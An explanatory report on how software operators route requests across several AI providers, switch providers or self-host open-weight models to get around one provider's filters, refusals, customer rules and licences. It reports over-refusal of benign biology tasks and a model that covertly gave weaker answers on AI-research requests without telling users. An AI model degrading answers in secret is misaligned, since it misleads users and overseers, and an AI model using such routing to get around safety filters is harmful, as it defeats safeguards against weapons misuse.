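# Model routing, provider switching and self-hosted open models as ways around one AI provider's limits

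## Provider limits, operators and the ways to use more than one model

Many companies that sell a product based on a large language model (a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary language) did not train the model themselves. They pay a supplier such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google for access. Their software sends each request to the supplier's computers through an application programming interface, or API, and receives an answer. The supplier decides what customers may use the model for, which requests it blocks and whom it accepts as a customer. Customers can adjust only some of these limits. A company that finds the others too restrictive can spread its requests over several suppliers' models, move to a different supplier, or run a downloadable model on machines it controls.

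### A request that no setting unlocks

A small firm might sell drug companies protein-design software in which a language model chooses the scientific tools, sets their parameters and reads the results. A customer might ask it for a protein that binds tightly to EGFR, a human protein and a common target of cancer drugs. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) included this task in *RefusalBench* as one of the harmless items in a set of 141 biology prompts, which they gave to 19 models. They studied refusals because, in a chain that runs from structure prediction through sequence design to simulation, a refusal at any step ends the whole run.

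Suppose the firm built its product on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut biology-related blocks by about 85%, and everyday health and educational questions should benefit most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which includes designing a binder for EGFR, remained blocked, and the system sends them to Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Anthropic says it kept these restrictions because the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, who could disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research. Legitimate research can overlap with dangerous work. For example, the scientists who developed captopril,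 a drug for high blood pressure, first had to isolate toxic components of snake venom.

The firm steers the model mainly through the system prompt, a standing instruction that its software sends ahead of every request. It could write there that its customers are licensed drug developers, but an operator cannot get past a limit of this kind with such wording. Weidener and colleagues tested four alternative system prompts on five models, including two Claude models older than Fable 5. Both Claude models refused every prompt about dangerous pathogens and toxins, whatever the wording of the system prompt. The wording made some difference on harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still refused between 41.7% and 61.7% of them.

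An operator can apply for an exemption, but unlike a setting, this requires the provider to review the applicant, and the provider may refuse. Anthropic runs a Life Sciences Verification Program that gives approved professionals more permissive safeguards on some models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a parallel scheme for security work, with three tiers of access. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" and offers less restricted service to select institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI. Applicants under OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* must show a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. A university laboratory may meet these requirements easily,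 but a four-person software company whose customers do the actual research will find it harder.

### Developers, providers, operators and users

Four parties stand between the training of a model and the person who reads its answer. The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The provider serves it to customers over an API. The operator, here the protein-design firm, builds a product or an internal tool on it, and the user is the person at the other end of that product. (Anthropic's own policy calls everyone who submits inputs a "user", operators included.)

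A model's developer is often also its provider, but other companies can provide it too. Anthropic serves Claude itself, and customers can also reach it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. This matters because some limits can come from the provider's service and others from the model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, when the company narrowed its biology filter in August 2026, the change took effect first on its own platform and was due to reach the other companies' clouds later. In the meantime, two operators using the same model could be subject to different filters.

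### The four layers of a floor

A provider's floor is the set of limits that no operator setting can remove. An exemption lowers the floor for one customer only. The floor has four layers, which stop an operator in different ways.

The first limit is the provider's contract terms. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 12 November, sets "Universal Usage Standards", which are prohibitions that apply to all users and all use cases. The policy binds businesses on the API, customers who reach Claude through a cloud company, and the end users of whatever those businesses build. The contract itself does not block requests, but Anthropic may warn a customer who breaks it, or slow, suspend or end the customer's access. An operator can therefore break the terms by making a request that the model answers without refusing.

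Classifier filters act on the request itself. A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks what goes into the main model or comes out of it, and a block it imposes is called a classifier refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists categories of these refusals, including "bio" for possible biological harm, "cyber" for work such as malware development, and "frontier_llm" for help with building competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. Anthropic warns that benign or beneficial work can also trigger the filter in each of these categories. Some of these blocks are deliberate, because Anthropic keeps a safety margin around the dangerous area and blocks requests inside it that are very likely harmless. The checks also cover everything the model reads, so a scientific paper that the protein-design firm's software fetched from the web can set off a block even if nobody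 typed anything suspicious.

A trained refusal, by contrast, is text that the model itself writes because it was trained to decline. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) at the think tank The Future of Free Speech sent 64 lawful but controversial prompts to each of eight models. They reached two of them, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 4, through the same Google service. Llama 4 was among the most open of the eight, while Qwen3 was uniquely restrictive on sensitive issues. Because both ran on the same service, the difference most likely lies in the models, and the researchers connect it to the Chinese state's control over AI-generated content.

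An operator often cannot tell from a refusal which of these two layers produced it. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the Claude refusals they collected fell under a single reason, safety policy. They took this as a sign that the refusals followed a few stock templates, but declined to say whether the model or a filter was responsible. The distinction matters because running the same model outside the provider's service removes the provider's filter but not the model's trained behavior.

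The last layer restricts who can be a customer, regardless of what they request. Under Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), a company is barred, wherever it operates, if firms headquartered in unsupported regions such as China own more than 50% of it, directly or indirectly. If a Chinese pharmaceutical group bought a majority of the protein-design firm, the firm would lose access to Claude for its invoices and marketing copy as well as its proteins. Other providers also restrict whom they serve. OpenAI's products are also unavailable within China, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ's report on Anthropic's change.

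Some limits are hidden from the user. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic had designed it to recognise requests aimed at developing frontier language models and to become less effective on them without telling the user. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) traces this rule to the technical document accompanying the model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible. An operator who meets a hidden limit gets a poor answer instead of a refusal, and may well blame their own prompt.

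### Three ways out

A router is software or a service that sends each request to one of several models through a single interface. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* describes a version in which the operator lists models in order of preference. If the first model returns an error, which can include a moderation flag, the service tries the next. A model that takes over in this way is called a fallback. Anthropic also offers fallbacks but permits only certain other Claude models in that role, so the request never goes to another company's model.

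Changing provider means rebuilding the product on another company's model and accepting that company's minimum restrictions instead of the previous provider's. Self-hosting means running an open-weight model on hardware the operator owns or rents. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run them under its licence. An operator that self-hosts becomes its own provider, though someone else is still the model's developer.

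### What several models decline together

We can compare these options by numbering the models available to an operator 1, 2, 3 and so on, and writing Rᵢ for the set of requests that model i declines. All four layers contribute to Rᵢ. It contains whatever the filter blocks, whatever the model refuses and, assuming the operator keeps its contracts, whatever the contract forbids. A request also counts as declined if the provider has deliberately weakened the answer. If the provider will not accept a company as a customer, Rᵢ contains every request for that company.

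An operator that uses only model 1 is limited by R₁, the set of requests that model declines. With three models, the operator is limited only by the requests all three decline, R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ R₃. Adding another model either shrinks this set or leaves it unchanged.

Here is an invented case with ten requests, A to J. "No" means the model declines, "yes" means it answers well, and "weak" means it answers too poorly to be useful.

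| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | weak |
| Model 2 | yes | yes | weak | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | weak |
| Model 3 | weak | weak | weak | weak | no | yes | no | no | yes | weak |

Model 1 declines five requests, A to E. The operator adds model 2, which accepts A, B and C, and then model 3, which accepts D. Only E is still declined by every model, so by this count the operator has got around four-fifths of its limits.

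This count overstates the benefit of using several models, because it treats a useless answer as a way around a refusal. Let Kᵢ be the set of requests that model i could do well if it did not decline, and suppose that models 1 and 2 could do everything they refuse. Request C then has no good answer, because only model 1 could do it and model 1 declines, and neither does request D, because the only two models that could do it both decline. The shared floor is the set of requests that at least one available model could do well but that every such model declines. In the example it contains C, D and E, three requests instead of one. Having three models still helps the operator, since six requests get good answers instead of four, but all of that gain comes from model 2. Model 3 refuses the fewest requests but adds nothing, because model 1 already handles the two that model 3 answers well. Request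 J is outside the shared floor because no model can do it, so its failure is not due to any provider's limits.

The capability condition matters for the protein-design firm. Anthropic sends blocked biology requests to Opus 5 because that model is less capable in biology and could give a malicious user less help. Honest users may find it a poor substitute for the same reason, depending on the task. Opus 5 may be able to handle a routine binder but not a difficult one, and the firm can't tell from a list of refusals which tasks are within its ability.

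Rᵢ describes a model as a particular provider serves it, so the same parameters on two platforms can have two different sets of refusals. It should also be dated, because refusals change over time. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) follows models on 542 biology prompts written by specialists. Between 29 October and 5 November 2026, the share of benign and close-to-boundary questions that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, while it still refused nearly all the hazardous ones. xAI's Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of the hazardous prompts in early October and about 80% a month later. SecureBio traced both shifts to blocks at the API, which means that the providers had adjusted their filters on products already in use. A firm that chose its fallback in September could have been relying on outdated information about refusals by November.

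### Escape and pluralism

The shared floor shows only whether a particular operator can get a particular request served. If at least one capable model will design the EGFR binder, the firm has escaped the limit, regardless of how that model handles anyone else's requests.

Value pluralism here means that people with different reasonable values can each get AI that serves them on their own terms. One operator getting around a provider's limits is weak evidence that the market as a whole achieves this. The protein-design firm may find its model in a market where every provider takes the same position on, say, religious teaching or political persuasion, and where a seminary or a campaign group finds nothing that suits it. Conversely, a market might offer models with widely different outlooks while a firm can buy only a few of them because of who its majority owner is.

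Serving someone's values also takes more than answering their requests. In tests by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, every model except DeepSeek's was more willing to write abstract arguments about a contested topic than social media posts about it. With those models, an activist who wants to spread a position is more likely to be refused than a student who wants to understand it. A comparison of refusals can detect this difference if it includes requests for both arguments and posts, but it cannot detect when every model answers both and all the answers lean the same way.

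## What happens when a router meets a refusal

Suppose the protein-design firm sends its requests through OpenRouter and lists three models in order of preference: a Claude model, then one from each of two other developers. A customer asks for the EGFR binder and the Claude model declines. Whether OpenRouter then passes the request to the second model depends mostly on the form in which the refusal comes back.

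### A declined request in OpenRouter

OpenRouter runs some checks before it contacts any provider. It rejects the request if the firm has run out of credit or reached a spending limit. The firm can also set up its own guardrails, such as a content filter or a detector for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model reads). When a guardrail blocks a request, OpenRouter returns a 403, one of the standard codes web services use to report how a request went. Codes in the 400s and 500s mean the request failed, and 200 means it succeeded.

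If the request passes these checks, OpenRouter picks a provider for the first model, which several companies may serve. It favours providers with no significant outage in the last 30 seconds and, among those, cheaper ones, weighting each by the inverse square of its price. In OpenRouter's own example, it is about nine times as likely to first try a provider that charges $1 per million tokens (the word fragments used to measure text) as one that charges $3. If the chosen provider is down or limiting traffic, OpenRouter by default tries another provider of the same model. It moves to a different model only if the operator has supplied a list of models.

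A prompt that is too long for the first model calls for a different model, and so does a moderation flag, which means a provider has declined the content. OpenRouter reasons that another provider of the same model can't fix either problem. This may not always be true for moderation, because two providers of the same Claude model can apply different filters for a time.

OpenRouter tries the models on the list in order, once each, until one succeeds. The response names the model that answered, and the firm pays that model's price. If every model fails, the firm gets the last one's error. Many products stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it, and OpenRouter stops trying alternatives once part of an answer has reached the operator. A filter that trips halfway through an answer therefore ends the request, though it could have sent the request to the next model if it had tripped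 before the first word.

### LiteLLM's separate lists

By default, OpenRouter uses the same list of fallback models for refusals, over-long prompts and outages. LiteLLM, a router that operators can run themselves, uses separate lists. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* describes one list for content-policy errors, one for prompts that exceed the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), and one for all other errors, such as rate limits. Providers word their errors differently, so LiteLLM translates each error into a common type before picking the matching list.

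The separation is useful because the best substitute depends on what went wrong. In an outage, the firm wants the model most like the one it lost. For a very long scientific paper, it wants a model with a larger context window. After a refusal, it would want a model with different limits, because a closely related one may well refuse again. LiteLLM's own example of a content-policy fallback switches from OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud to Claude.

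If a prompt is too long and the operator has set a context-window fallback list for that model, LiteLLM tries only the models on that list. If they all fail, it returns an error, even if the general fallback list contains a model that could have handled the prompt. LiteLLM also logs which model the operator originally requested and how many fallbacks it attempted, so the firm can count how often its first choice failed.

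### Refusals that do not look like errors

Both routers were built to react to errors, but many refusals are not errors. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three forms of refusal from its API. A request that fails a validation check, including a copyright check, produces an error in the 400s. A classifier refusal returns a success code, 200, with "refusal" in the field for why the model stopped. A trained refusal is a standard text response, so the firm's software receives a success code and some prose, as it would for a finished design. Someone or something has to read the prose to detect the refusal.

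Anthropic's documentation has been inconsistent on this point. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), the company's guide for the June launch of Fable 5, stated that trained refusals carry the refusal mark too. An operator who relied on that guide might wait for a mark that will not appear.

Azure's filter for OpenAI models can return an error. *KB002*, a help page from the software vendor EverWorker, reproduces one with code 400 and the label "content_filter". Turning the filter off does not remove the model's trained refusals. In a case discussed on a Microsoft help page, an operator disabled the filters and still received stock apologies, and an answer there gives the model's own refusal behaviour as the likely cause.

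The table shows what happens to the firm's request in OpenRouter, depending on how the first model declines.

| How the first model declines | What comes back | What OpenRouter does |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's filter rejects the request | An error code | Tries the next model |
| Claude's classifier blocks the request before any output | A success code and a refusal mark | Can try the next model |
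| Claude's classifier interrupts a streamed answer | Part of an answer, then a refusal mark | Stops there |
| The model writes a refusal | A success code and ordinary text | Delivers the text |
| The model gives a deliberately weakened answer | A success code and ordinary text | Delivers the text |

The second row uses "can" because OpenRouter does not classify a marked refusal as an error. According to its documentation, OpenRouter still falls back to another model before any output "when routing allows it". For the cases in the last two rows, OpenRouter advises operators to validate responses themselves when correctness matters.

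This changes the result of the earlier example with ten requests, where an operator with three models got good answers to six (A, B, F, G, H and I), assuming that every refusal sent the request to the next model. Suppose instead that model 1's filter blocks A, C and D, while the model itself was trained to refuse B and E. The router sends A to model 2, which does it well. But the router delivers model 1's written refusal of B as if it were an answer, although model 2 could have done B too. The operator now gets five good answers instead of six.

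R₁, the set of requests that model 1 declines, consists of M₁, where the router can detect the refusal, and T₁, where the refusal comes back as ordinary text. If the router tries model 1 and then model 2, the operator can't get answers to the requests in T₁ ∪ (M₁ ∩ R₂), where R₂ is the set that model 2 declines. This set always contains R₁ ∩ R₂, and the two are equal only if model 2 also declines everything in T₁. The order of the models also matters, because the router never sends the requests in T₁ to a later model.

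An operator can close part of this gap by checking the answers. LiteLLM lets the operator write a rule that inspects the text of each answer and can mark the call as failed, which triggers a fallback. A rule that searches for typical refusal wording will miss weakened answers and refusals phrased in a new way, and it may reject a good answer that happens to contain that wording. To catch weakened answers, the protein-design firm would have to test the work itself, for example by simulating whether the proposed binder binds.

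Undetected refusals also distort comparisons between models. *Fallbacks*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a test run ending in a refusal typically scores zero, the same as a genuine failure at the task. A firm choosing models by these scores could conclude that a model was bad at protein design when it had only declined to try.

### Anthropic's refusal categories

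The mark on a Claude refusal usually comes with a category, which affects what an operator can do next. Anthropic lists categories for biology, cybersecurity and competing AI models, as well as "general_harms", for other areas of its usage policy, and "reasoning_extraction", for requests that ask the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer. The category can be blank.

Operators often have a model fill in a "reasoning" field before its answer so that the output is easier to check. That instruction, whether in a system prompt or a tool description, can trigger a "reasoning_extraction" refusal even when the request is otherwise harmless. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category and tells operators to change the prompt instead. They can still ask for a short explanation of an answer, or read a summary of the reasoning that the API supplies separately.

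The category for competing models, "frontier_llm", protects a commercial term, whereas the biology and cybersecurity categories are meant to prevent harm. A dangerous laboratory method is just as dangerous if another company's model explains it, so another provider has its own reason to block the request. Another provider may also restrict building rival models to protect its own business, but it has no commercial reason to enforce Anthropic's rule against building rivals to Claude. An operator could trigger Anthropic's filter without competing with anyone, as the protein-design firm might while training a small model to sort its simulation results. A second provider would be more likely to help in that case than with a blocked question about toxins.

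### Fallback inside one company

OpenRouter can switch to the next model after an outage, a rate limit or an over-long prompt. Anthropic's own fallback service switches only after a classifier refusal, so if the requested model is overloaded or down, the operator gets the error. Neither service switches in response to a trained refusal written as ordinary text.

An operator can let Anthropic choose the substitute based on the refusal's category, or name up to three models from a permitted list. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists two permitted substitutes for Fable 5.2, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists those for the other models, except Haiku 5.5, whose entry comes from UK AISI.

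| Requested model | Permitted substitutes |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Fable 5.1, Fable 5 | Opus 4.8, Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8, Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5 |
| Haiku 5.5 | None |

The list of permitted substitutes changes, and other documents can be out of date. When Fable 5 launched, Opus 4.8 was its only permitted substitute, and UK AISI's page for Inspect still lists only Opus 4.8. Anthropic publishes the current list for each model through its API.

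An internal fallback always uses an older or less capable Claude model, which Anthropic allows to answer some requests that it blocks on a stronger one. For some categories of request, Anthropic recommends no substitute and the refusal stands, so an internal fallback gets around a limit only where Anthropic allows a weaker model to answer. When the fallback is to another provider, that provider's judgement of the request replaces Anthropic's.

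The internal service has one technical advantage over OpenRouter. If a classifier interrupts a streamed answer, OpenRouter would stop, but the internal service's substitute model can continue from the text written so far.

Once a refusal has moved a conversation to the substitute model, Anthropic sends later turns directly to the substitute for about an hour, because the first model would probably decline again. If the protein-design firm runs a whole project as one conversation, a single blocked step could also move the harmless steps after it to the weaker model. If the substitute is overloaded, the operator gets the original refusal. Users of Anthropic's own apps can turn off automatic switching. The conversation then pauses after a refusal, and the user can edit the message or choose another model.

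The two services are easy to confuse because OpenRouter accepts requests in Anthropic's format, including the setting that names fallback models. OpenRouter handles this setting itself instead of passing it to Anthropic, and applies its own, wider list of triggers for switching models. If a firm moved its software from Anthropic's API to OpenRouter without changing the setting, its product could start switching models during outages instead of reporting an error.

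### What the next model does not receive

A fallback model receives the conversation but may not receive the previous model's internal reasoning. Many current models reason before they answer, and a provider can return this reasoning in encrypted form for the operator's software to send back on the next turn. Another company's model can't decrypt it, so LiteLLM drops the unreadable part and the new model reasons afresh. Suppose Claude has spent several turns ruling out candidate binders for EGFR. The new model sees the messages and simulation results, but not any objection that appeared only in Claude's internal reasoning, so it may propose a candidate that Claude had already rejected.

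The same loss can occur between two Claude models. Fable 5.2 can read the reasoning of several other Claude models, including Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, but the only other model that can read Fable 5.2's reasoning is its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2. A conversation can therefore keep its reasoning when it moves up to Fable 5.2, but it loses Fable 5.2's reasoning when a refusal sends it down to Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, reasoning that a new model or account can't use never causes an error. The API omits it and Claude answers without it, so the operator may not notice.

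Switching also costs money. Providers can store a processed copy of a conversation, called a prompt cache, and charge much less to read it than to create it. Each model needs its own cache. Bricken and colleagues report that for Opus 4.8, creating a short-lived cache costs 1.25 times the normal price of input text, and reading one costs a tenth of the normal price. On the first turn after a switch, the conversation so far would therefore cost 12.5 times as much as on a model that had already stored it. For most of its models, Anthropic refunds the difference if the retry goes to a permitted Claude substitute, but not if it goes to another company's model. Anthropic also charges for some refusals.

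Instructions tuned for one model may not suit the next, and Anthropic's migration guide lists many adjustments even for switching between Claude models. Fable 5.1 usually follows a prompt instruction to answer without deliberating, but in Anthropic's tests Fable 5.2 kept thinking at medium effort and above. Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Fable 5.2 to high, so the same request can produce a different cost, speed and result. Other differences stop the software from working. In LiteLLM's example, a request that forces the model to use a tool worked on Fable 5 but fails on Fable 5.1 unless it is changed.

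Anthropic advises customers to rerun their own tests before they migrate. A planned move leaves time for that, but a router may switch models in the middle of a job and send the second model a prompt written for the first. A firm that uses a router would have to test its prompts on every model in the router's list beforehand, and again whenever one of those models changed.

After a switch, it can also be hard to tell which model did the work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how this affected independent tests. On Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long tasks with checkable results, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. It flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through, and only a separate log recorded the change. The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted the substitute's answers, so its scores blended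 two models. Vals AI, another testing firm, published one set of scores that included the substitute's answers and another that treated each refusal as a failure. The protein-design firm's customers could face the same problem if they compared two designs without knowing that different models had produced them.

### The router's own rules

Reaching a model through a router doesn't release the operator from the provider's contract. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026) require the operator to follow the terms of each model it uses and to make its own customers follow them. They also make the operator responsible for checking whether those terms allow its intended use. The router's fallback can't do this check, because it responds to errors, and breaking a contract term doesn't produce one. OpenRouter's guide to reliability suggests "an unfiltered model" as the remedy for a moderation refusal,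 but that model's terms may still forbid the request.

Restrictions on who may be a customer also apply through a router. OpenRouter's terms forbid using it to reach a model whose provider excludes the customer's country or organisation, including through a proxy or VPN. The protein-design firm could not keep using Claude through OpenRouter under majority Chinese ownership. Each provider keeps sole control over access to its model, and OpenRouter may cut off a customer at a provider's request, possibly without notice.

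OpenRouter adds limits of its own. It may screen, edit or block any input that it judges to violate its terms or to be "otherwise objectionable or illegal", and it uses automated tools to look for known child sexual abuse material and malware. Its terms also require written approval for red teaming, which they define to include jailbreaking, prompt injection and other adversarial attempts to compromise a model or break its terms. If Q is the set of requests that the router itself blocks, the requests that fail for an operator with three models include at least Q ∪ (R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ R₃). Adding more models can shrink the intersection but not Q. The size of Q in practice is hard to judge from the terms, which give OpenRouter wide discretion but don't state how often it uses it.

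The router is also one more service that can fail. In August 2025, a database outage took OpenRouter's routing down for about 50 minutes. A list of fallback models doesn't help during such an outage, because the router has to be online to use it. An operator that runs LiteLLM on its own machines doesn't depend on OpenRouter's servers or screening, but it has to keep the router working itself. If it uses its own account with each provider, it also deals directly with that provider's contract, filters and rules on customers.

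## Which limits remain when an operator runs an open-weight model itself

A firm that runs LiteLLM on its own machines still sends every request to some provider. If it also runs an open-weight model on those machines, its requests no longer go to an outside provider. This removes two limits, the provider's filters and its rules on who may be a customer. The developer's licence replaces the provider's contract, and the model's trained refusals remain.

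### Filters, refusals and missing knowledge

In October 2026, Meta released Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model built for coding and long, multi-step tasks. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), anyone can download the weights from sites such as the public model library Hugging Face. If the protein-design firm does so, Meta can't put a classifier in front of the firm's copy, slow it down or cut it off. The same is true of Chinese models. Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* explains that once a model runs on the operator's own hardware, the company that made it can't access the operator's data or control how the operator uses the model.

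The firm's limits also become more stable. SecureBio saw providers change what their APIs blocked within weeks, on models already in use. A downloaded copy changes only when the firm changes it, so a test of its refusals stays valid as long as the firm keeps the same files and settings.

Trained refusals remain when an operator runs the model itself because they come from the model's parameters, though further training can weaken them. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because its weights would be open. A developer can't filter what people ask a downloaded model, so it has a reason to train the model to refuse more. An open-weight release may therefore refuse some requests that the developer's own service would have left to a filter.

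Gaps in the training data also remain. If a developer left out a body of research, the model can't draw on it, no matter who runs the model. The operator sees a poor or mistaken answer instead of a refusal. In the earlier notation, a refusal puts a request into Rᵢ, the set that model i declines, while a gap can take it out of Kᵢ, the set that model i could do well. Operators will struggle to find such gaps in advance because the training data of open-weight models is still a black box, as Kulp (2026) points out in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*. An operator can partly make up for a gap by including relevant papers in its prompts.

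The example with ten requests, where three models left a shared floor of C, D and E, shows how much self-hosting might gain. Suppose model 2 is an open-weight model that the operator had been renting. The host's filter blocked D and F, and the model was trained to refuse E and G. When the operator runs model 2 itself, D gets a good answer for the first time. F also gets through, but model 1 already handled it. Model 2 still refuses E and does C badly on any hardware, so the shared floor shrinks from three requests to two.

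### What the licences forbid

Some licences for open-weight models leave the operator almost free, while others bring back limits much like a provider's usage policy.

The MIT licence, common in open-source software, is among the least restrictive. It lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the software for any purpose, as long as copies keep the copyright notice. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under it in June 2026, and the research firm SemiAnalysis quotes Z.ai's promise of "no regional limits". If a Chinese group bought the protein-design firm, the firm would lose Claude but could keep GLM-5.2. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, which has more detailed patent terms but also doesn't restrict what the model is used for.

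Meta's older Llama 4 has much tighter terms. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) incorporates the separate *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which bans unlawful uses and some work that is often legal, including military applications and the operation of critical infrastructure or heavy machinery. The policy also lists "regulated/controlled substances" among activities that risk death or injury. If the protein-design firm had a customer working on a new opioid painkiller, the firm would need to ask a lawyer whether the policy allowed the job. The policy also forbids users to remove safety measures intentionally, so the licence can prohibit a change that the operator is technically able to make to the model.

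Self-hosting removes a provider's account rules, but Llama 4's terms also restrict who may use it. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out needs a licence from Meta, which Meta may refuse. A company based mainly in the European Union has no right to run Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, though it may use another company's product that contains them.

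Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, restricts large businesses instead of particular uses. Its licence for Kimi K2, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*, is the MIT text plus a requirement that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the name "Kimi K2". The licence for the newer Kimi K3 keeps a similar rule and adds one for companies that rent the model out. If such a company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 months, it must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use.

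This rule probably doesn't apply to the protein-design firm, because the licence exempts products that contain the model only as part of specific features. The firm would lose that exemption if it sold customers direct access to the model and let them control the prompts. The revenue test could then apply even to a small firm after a takeover, because the new parent's revenue counts. A company that uses Kimi K3 only internally is exempt from both the revenue rule and the display rule.

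Other licences set different limits. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes Z.ai's August licence as almost word for word MIT, except that a company renting the model out must pass a Z.ai security review if its group's revenue exceeds $10 billion over 12 months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. Willison quotes the licence for Devstral 2, a coding model from the French company Mistral, as withholding all rights from companies above a certain monthly revenue. The developer site BestHub reports that MiniMax M2.7 requires written permission for any commercial use, and that users argued over whether coding with a self-hosted copy counts as commercial use.

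| Model | Licence | Uses it forbids | Who needs further permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | MIT | None | Nobody |
| Muse Glimmer | Apache 2.0 | None | Nobody |
| Kimi K2 | MIT with a display rule | None | Nobody |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Unlawful use | Companies that rent it out, above $20 million a year |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai's own | None reported | Companies that rent it out, above $10 billion a year |
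| Llama 4 | Meta's own, with a use policy | A long list, including some legal work | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at its release |
| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax's own | Not reported | Every commercial user |

None of these licences can block a request. An operator who uses Llama 4 for a forbidden purpose gets the same answers as anyone else, and Meta may never find out. The operator still takes a legal risk, because Meta can end the licence of an operator that breaks it, and the operator must then delete the model. Lawyers for large drug companies may also ask about licence compliance before signing a contract with a firm that runs the model.

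### Open models on someone else's servers

An operator can use an open-weight model without its own hardware. Meta lists Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq and Together AI among the companies that serve Muse Spark Open over an API. When Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, OpenRouter already offered the model from seven providers. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that most of them charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. An operator could therefore leave Moonshot's own service, and whatever filters it had, without paying more.

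An operator that used a host would have to accept the host's rules. A host is also a provider, which sets its own terms, chooses its customers and may run a filter. For example, OpenRouter's right to block input also applies to open models.

A customer who rents an open-weight model from a cloud company may have to follow the developer's licence as well as the host's terms. Databricks' *Applicable model developer licenses and terms* lists the Llama licences and use policies that come with Meta's models and makes customers responsible for following them. The same can be true of closed models such as Claude. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, which covers Amazon's model-hosting service, contains Anthropic's terms, including its usage policy and list of supported regions.

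A developer can also influence which hosts offer its model. The newsletter Interconnected calls Kimi K3's $20 million threshold "comically low" and says that almost every cloud platform reselling models already exceeds it. Most hosts therefore need an agreement with Moonshot, which could use it to set conditions for their customers. BestHub reports that Ollama, a company that helps people run open models, began offering MiniMax M2.7 as a cloud service only after obtaining a commercial licence.

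The limits an operator will face therefore depend on the licence and on who runs the model, not just on whether the model is called "open".

| Layer | Closed model from its developer | Open-weight model from a host | Open-weight model on the operator's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on customers | The developer's | The host's, plus any in the licence | Only those in the licence |
| Contract terms | The developer's | The host's, plus the licence | The licence |
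| Filters | The developer's | The host's, if it runs any | Only the operator's own |
| Trained refusals | Present | Present | Present |

If a host drops a rented open-weight model, raises its price or adds a filter, the operator can still look for another host with the same weights, or run them itself. The prompts it has tuned for that model should mostly still work, so it avoids much of the retesting that changing models requires.

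### Laws that apply to every option

The law applies to an operator whichever model it runs and on whatever machine. The US Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 makes it a crime to develop a toxin for use as a weapon, with or without an AI model's help. Llama 4's use policy names this law and Kimi K3's licence requires users to obey applicable law, so an operator that breaks the law may also lose its licence to use the model.

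Rules for particular activities also apply when an operator hosts the model itself. The European Union's AI Act bans employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer that moves a banned system from a rented model to a self-hosted one is still breaking the Act. A company that needs a licence to give medical or legal advice needs it whichever model drafts the advice.

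The AI Act treats some open models more leniently, but the relief goes to their developers. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that the Act's open-source exemption does not cover frontier models, so a developer of a very capable model can't avoid the Act's heavier duties by publishing the weights. Governments may also restrict open weights directly in the future, which would affect what operators can download.

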